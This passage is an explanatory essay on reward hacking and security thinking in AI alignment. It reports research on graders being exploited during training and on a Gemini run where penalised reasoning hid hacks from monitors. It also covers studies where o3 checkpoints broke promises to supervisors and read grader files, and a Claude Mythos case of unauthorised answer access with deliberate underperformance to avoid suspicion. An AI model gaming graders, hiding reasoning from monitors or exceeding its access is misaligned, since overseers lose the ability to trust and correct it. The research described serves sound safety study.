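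Pope conceded that hostile users search for weaknesses once a model is public. ChatGPT at the time behaved as OpenAI intended in most conversations, but a skilled prompter could quickly get around its training. Pope argued that the users were doing the searching, since ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards its own jailbreaks. He also did not think that good values require resistance to every possible input. Torture or starvation could make any person act badly, but we do not conclude from this that nobody has good values. It matters more whether a person or a model tries to avoid such situations.

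The argument is therefore about how developers give a model its values, and it does not apply to strangers who try to take control of someone's mail assistant.

### The reply that training is a search

One reader accepted that training is not an adversary, but described it as a search for a program that scores well on the examples provided. Many programs may score well without having the values that the developers wanted. If most scoring methods and sets of examples lead to such programs, developers need a security mindset to choose a method and examples that don't. The same reader said that a misaligned model would itself be an adversary, because it could look for ways around its developers' precautions.

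Pope agreed that if developers had created a misaligned AI, they would be in an adversarial position and a security mindset would be appropriate. But a misaligned AI that doesn't exist yet cannot interfere with today's research, which should aim never to create one. Pope thought the real alignment question was how to build an AI that does not game its specifications, and that researchers had made enormous progress on it. Models trained on large amounts of text had become much better at inferring what people meant from a few examples.

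Both sides accept that the mathematics of training is not hostile and that a misaligned AI might be, but they disagree about how easily training produces a misaligned AI. They also leave open whether a safeguard can fail in the way Pope describes without an intelligent opponent. Step 3 requires both that there is no opponent and that nothing else favours the cases the method misses.

An undirected search can find exploitable flaws, as TRRespass did with memory chips. A person had to start that program and decide to use the results, whereas in training an automatic process both tries out different behaviors and reinforces those that score well.

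### The demand for a working demonstration

Some critics consider this kind of argument worthless without an example. Hackers have a slogan, "PoC || GTFO", meaning roughly "show a proof of concept or go away". *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* recommends this standard as a remedy for too much purely verbal argument about alignment. It begins with a bias in how people judge predictions. People who vaguely predict trouble get more credit than people who vaguely predict calm, because changes are easier to remember than the many times things stayed the same.

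In the discussion of Pope's argument, one critic held that nobody is entitled to believe in a flaw without an example of it causing a real problem. The critic said that nobody worries much about Rowhammer because the demonstrations are slow and hard to carry out. Meltdown, a processor flaw, was disclosed in 2018 with a program that could read passwords from a password manager, and the critic believed that Intel took Meltdown seriously only because of such demonstrations.

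Rowhammer is a bad example for this purpose. Kim and colleagues had no exploit to show when they warned about it in 2014, and anyone who waited for proof lost a year. Demonstrations are also not always slow now, as ρHammer showed.

Others replied that the demand suits some claims better than others. A program's author can reasonably ask for proof when someone reports a particular hole, but a critic doesn't need to name a hole to doubt the author's claim to be almost certain that there are none. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has fixed crashes that showed signs of memory corruption because it presumed that somebody could exploit at least some of them with enough effort.

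Mozilla can presume this, according to a further comment, because security researchers have turned very similar errors into tens of thousands of serious exploits, whereas alignment researchers have no such record and disagree about what the real problems are. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects a particular quirk to lead to disaster. It does not support a developer's claim that a model is safe because nobody has found a flaw, since that claim also needs a track record.

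Demonstrations are also harder to judge in alignment than in computer security, where an attacker who gains administrator rights can prove it by using them. Pope contrasted this with a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to reward machines for human happiness, as recognised from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. Pope doubted that the proposal would work, but pointed out that the objection relies on an unproven belief about what rewards do to a learning system. Researchers can test a smaller version of that belief, that training will exploit errors in the way it is scored, and by 2026 they had quantitative results.

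### How training can exploit a grader

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task, an automated *grader* scores the result, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader might be a set of tests for code or another model that reads the answer. *Reward hacking* means scoring well in a way the developer did not intend, for example by disabling a difficult test instead of writing code that passes it.

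Pope advised against rewarding AIs for bad actions but admitted that avoiding this isn't easy, partly because developers often use a learned grader and don't know exactly what it rewards. A grader that is wrong about only a few answers can still have a large effect. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in one attempt out of 10,000, and each round of training multiplies the odds of the shortcut by 1.1 because it scores better than honest work. After 100 rounds, the odds are almost 13,800 times higher, and the model takes the shortcut in about 58 percent of its attempts. This can happen even if the model doesn't represent the grader at all. Each success makes the next one more likely, whereas a repeated Rowhammer attack has much the same chance of working each time.

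Researchers have begun to measure these pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, training on a greater variety of tasks favours strategies that work across many of them. One such strategy is to work out what the grader rewards, since every task in this kind of training has a grader. A trick that fools only one set of tests is of little use on other tasks.

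Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Google has described a case in which training made this safeguard less useful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

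During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common, while words about hacking in its reasoning became 61 percent less common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

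This is evidence against step 3 of Pope's argument. Reading the model's reasoning had been a fairly good way to catch hacks, and it became less reliable even though no intelligent opponent was working against it. Training penalized the model for writing about a shortcut, but shortcuts it didn't mention still scored well. Pope was right that the rules of training did not change, but the safeguard weakened anyway because it had become part of what the model was trained on.

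Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. If developers only observe the reasoning and never score it, this pressure is absent. Some selection remains if they discard models that fail a check and release one that passes, but choosing among a few finished models is a far weaker search than scoring a model's attempts throughout training. Step 3 is therefore much more plausible for methods whose results don't affect the training score.

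### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A model can come to exploit its grader's errors without representing the grader. A model that does represent the grader could also adapt to whatever it predicts the grader will reward. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that does what they want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive people. They defined *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, and measured it by changing those beliefs.

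The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents might describe a grader that prefers single quotation marks in code and users who prefer double ones. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy tends to use the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'.

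The documents had to describe two opposing preferences because, when the team had earlier described only one party's preference, models sometimes inferred that other parties shared it. A change in style might then have been an attempt to please users. The team also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise this as a test. In one example, gpt-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code in the style the user preferred.

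To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this was because that version had learned its preference less well and the original model already favoured the grader.

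They then tested four checkpoints, or saved copies, from different stages in the training of OpenAI's o3 model. The training aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader over other parties grew during training, though the growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Preferences between parties other than the grader changed much less, which suggests that the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

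In one test of honesty, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then cannot complete its task without breaking the promise. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
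|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model's belief that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify official reports, showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that outside researchers had trained to hack their rewards. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Learning to exploit particular graders may therefore make a model more inclined to follow graders in general, although the size of the effect varies widely.

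### Whether a grader is a boundary and reward a target

Most reward hacking crosses no trust boundary. If a grader gives full marks to a wrong answer, the model has only submitted an answer, as it was supposed to. The model does cross one if it reaches something its developers meant to keep from it. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 checkpoints looked for or read the grader's files in up to a third of samples on their tests for reward-seeking. Whether this crossed a boundary depends on whether the model had permission to open those files. They also cite a clearer case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task.

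A trust boundary needs two parties, and it is debatable whether a model in training counts as a party. Treating it as one with interests opposed to its developer's assumes what Pope disputes. But developers can enforce a boundary without settling this. An operating system stops a program from reading the kernel's memory whether the program is malicious or just badly written, and a developer can likewise keep the answers out of a model's reach whatever the model's motives, if it has any.

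Reward fits the definition of a privileged target quite well. It is a number that training uses to change the model's weights, without checking how the model earned it. A page table entry is powerful for much the same reason. Anyone who could choose the rewards could shape the finished model's behaviour. A grader's errors are also repeatable, because the same grader may score very many attempts.

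An exploit, however, also requires someone who uses the flaw to gain something they are not permitted to have. In ordinary reward hacking, bad behavior becomes more common and the developer gets a worse model, but nobody has to gain anything. This is closer to an accident than an attack, even though the process that finds the error is as persistent as an attacker.

The exception would be a model that had aims of its own and scored well to protect them, perhaps because low scores would lead to changes in its weights. Højmark and colleagues call this *instrumental* reward-seeking, as opposed to *terminal* reward-seeking, in which the model pursues approval for its own sake. Their method does not distinguish the two, since in both cases the model's behaviour follows what it expects the grader to reward. Only the instrumental kind would make the model the adversary in Yudkowsky's argument.

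### What the results leave open about hostile intent

The 87 percent figure comes from an intermediate checkpoint without safety training, after researchers had given it false beliefs, so it does not estimate how often any released model breaks its promises. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it was given any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded finishing did not make it much less honest. The opposite belief had a larger effect, cutting broken promises to 9 percent.

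That is hard to reconcile with a hostile model determined to resist its developers. The checkpoint followed a grader that, as far as it could tell, its developers had built. It did deceive the supervisor, and in one transcript it described the plan as deception in its reasoning, but its aim was to complete the task it had been given.

The Claude Mythos case is closer to what people fear. After gaining access to the correct answers, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Like an attacker, it took account of the people who might catch it. But it may have avoided suspicion only to keep a good score, and a single case is not evidence of a lasting aim. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

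Reward-seeking weakens the evidence from such tests even if the model is not hostile. A model that behaves well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour will pass most tests of its values, but passing is weak evidence of what it will do when it expects no grader or a different one. Memory chips do not pose this problem, because a weak cell flips under the same conditions whether a tester or an attacker is hammering it. Pope's argument does not solve the problem, because a training method can seem to produce good values 99 percent of the time if reward-seeking models also pass the test used to count successes.

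Developers can look for evidence that does not depend on what a model does or writes. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. If Anthropic used that monitor to penalise the model during training, the monitor could become less reliable, as the written reasoning did in Google's run.
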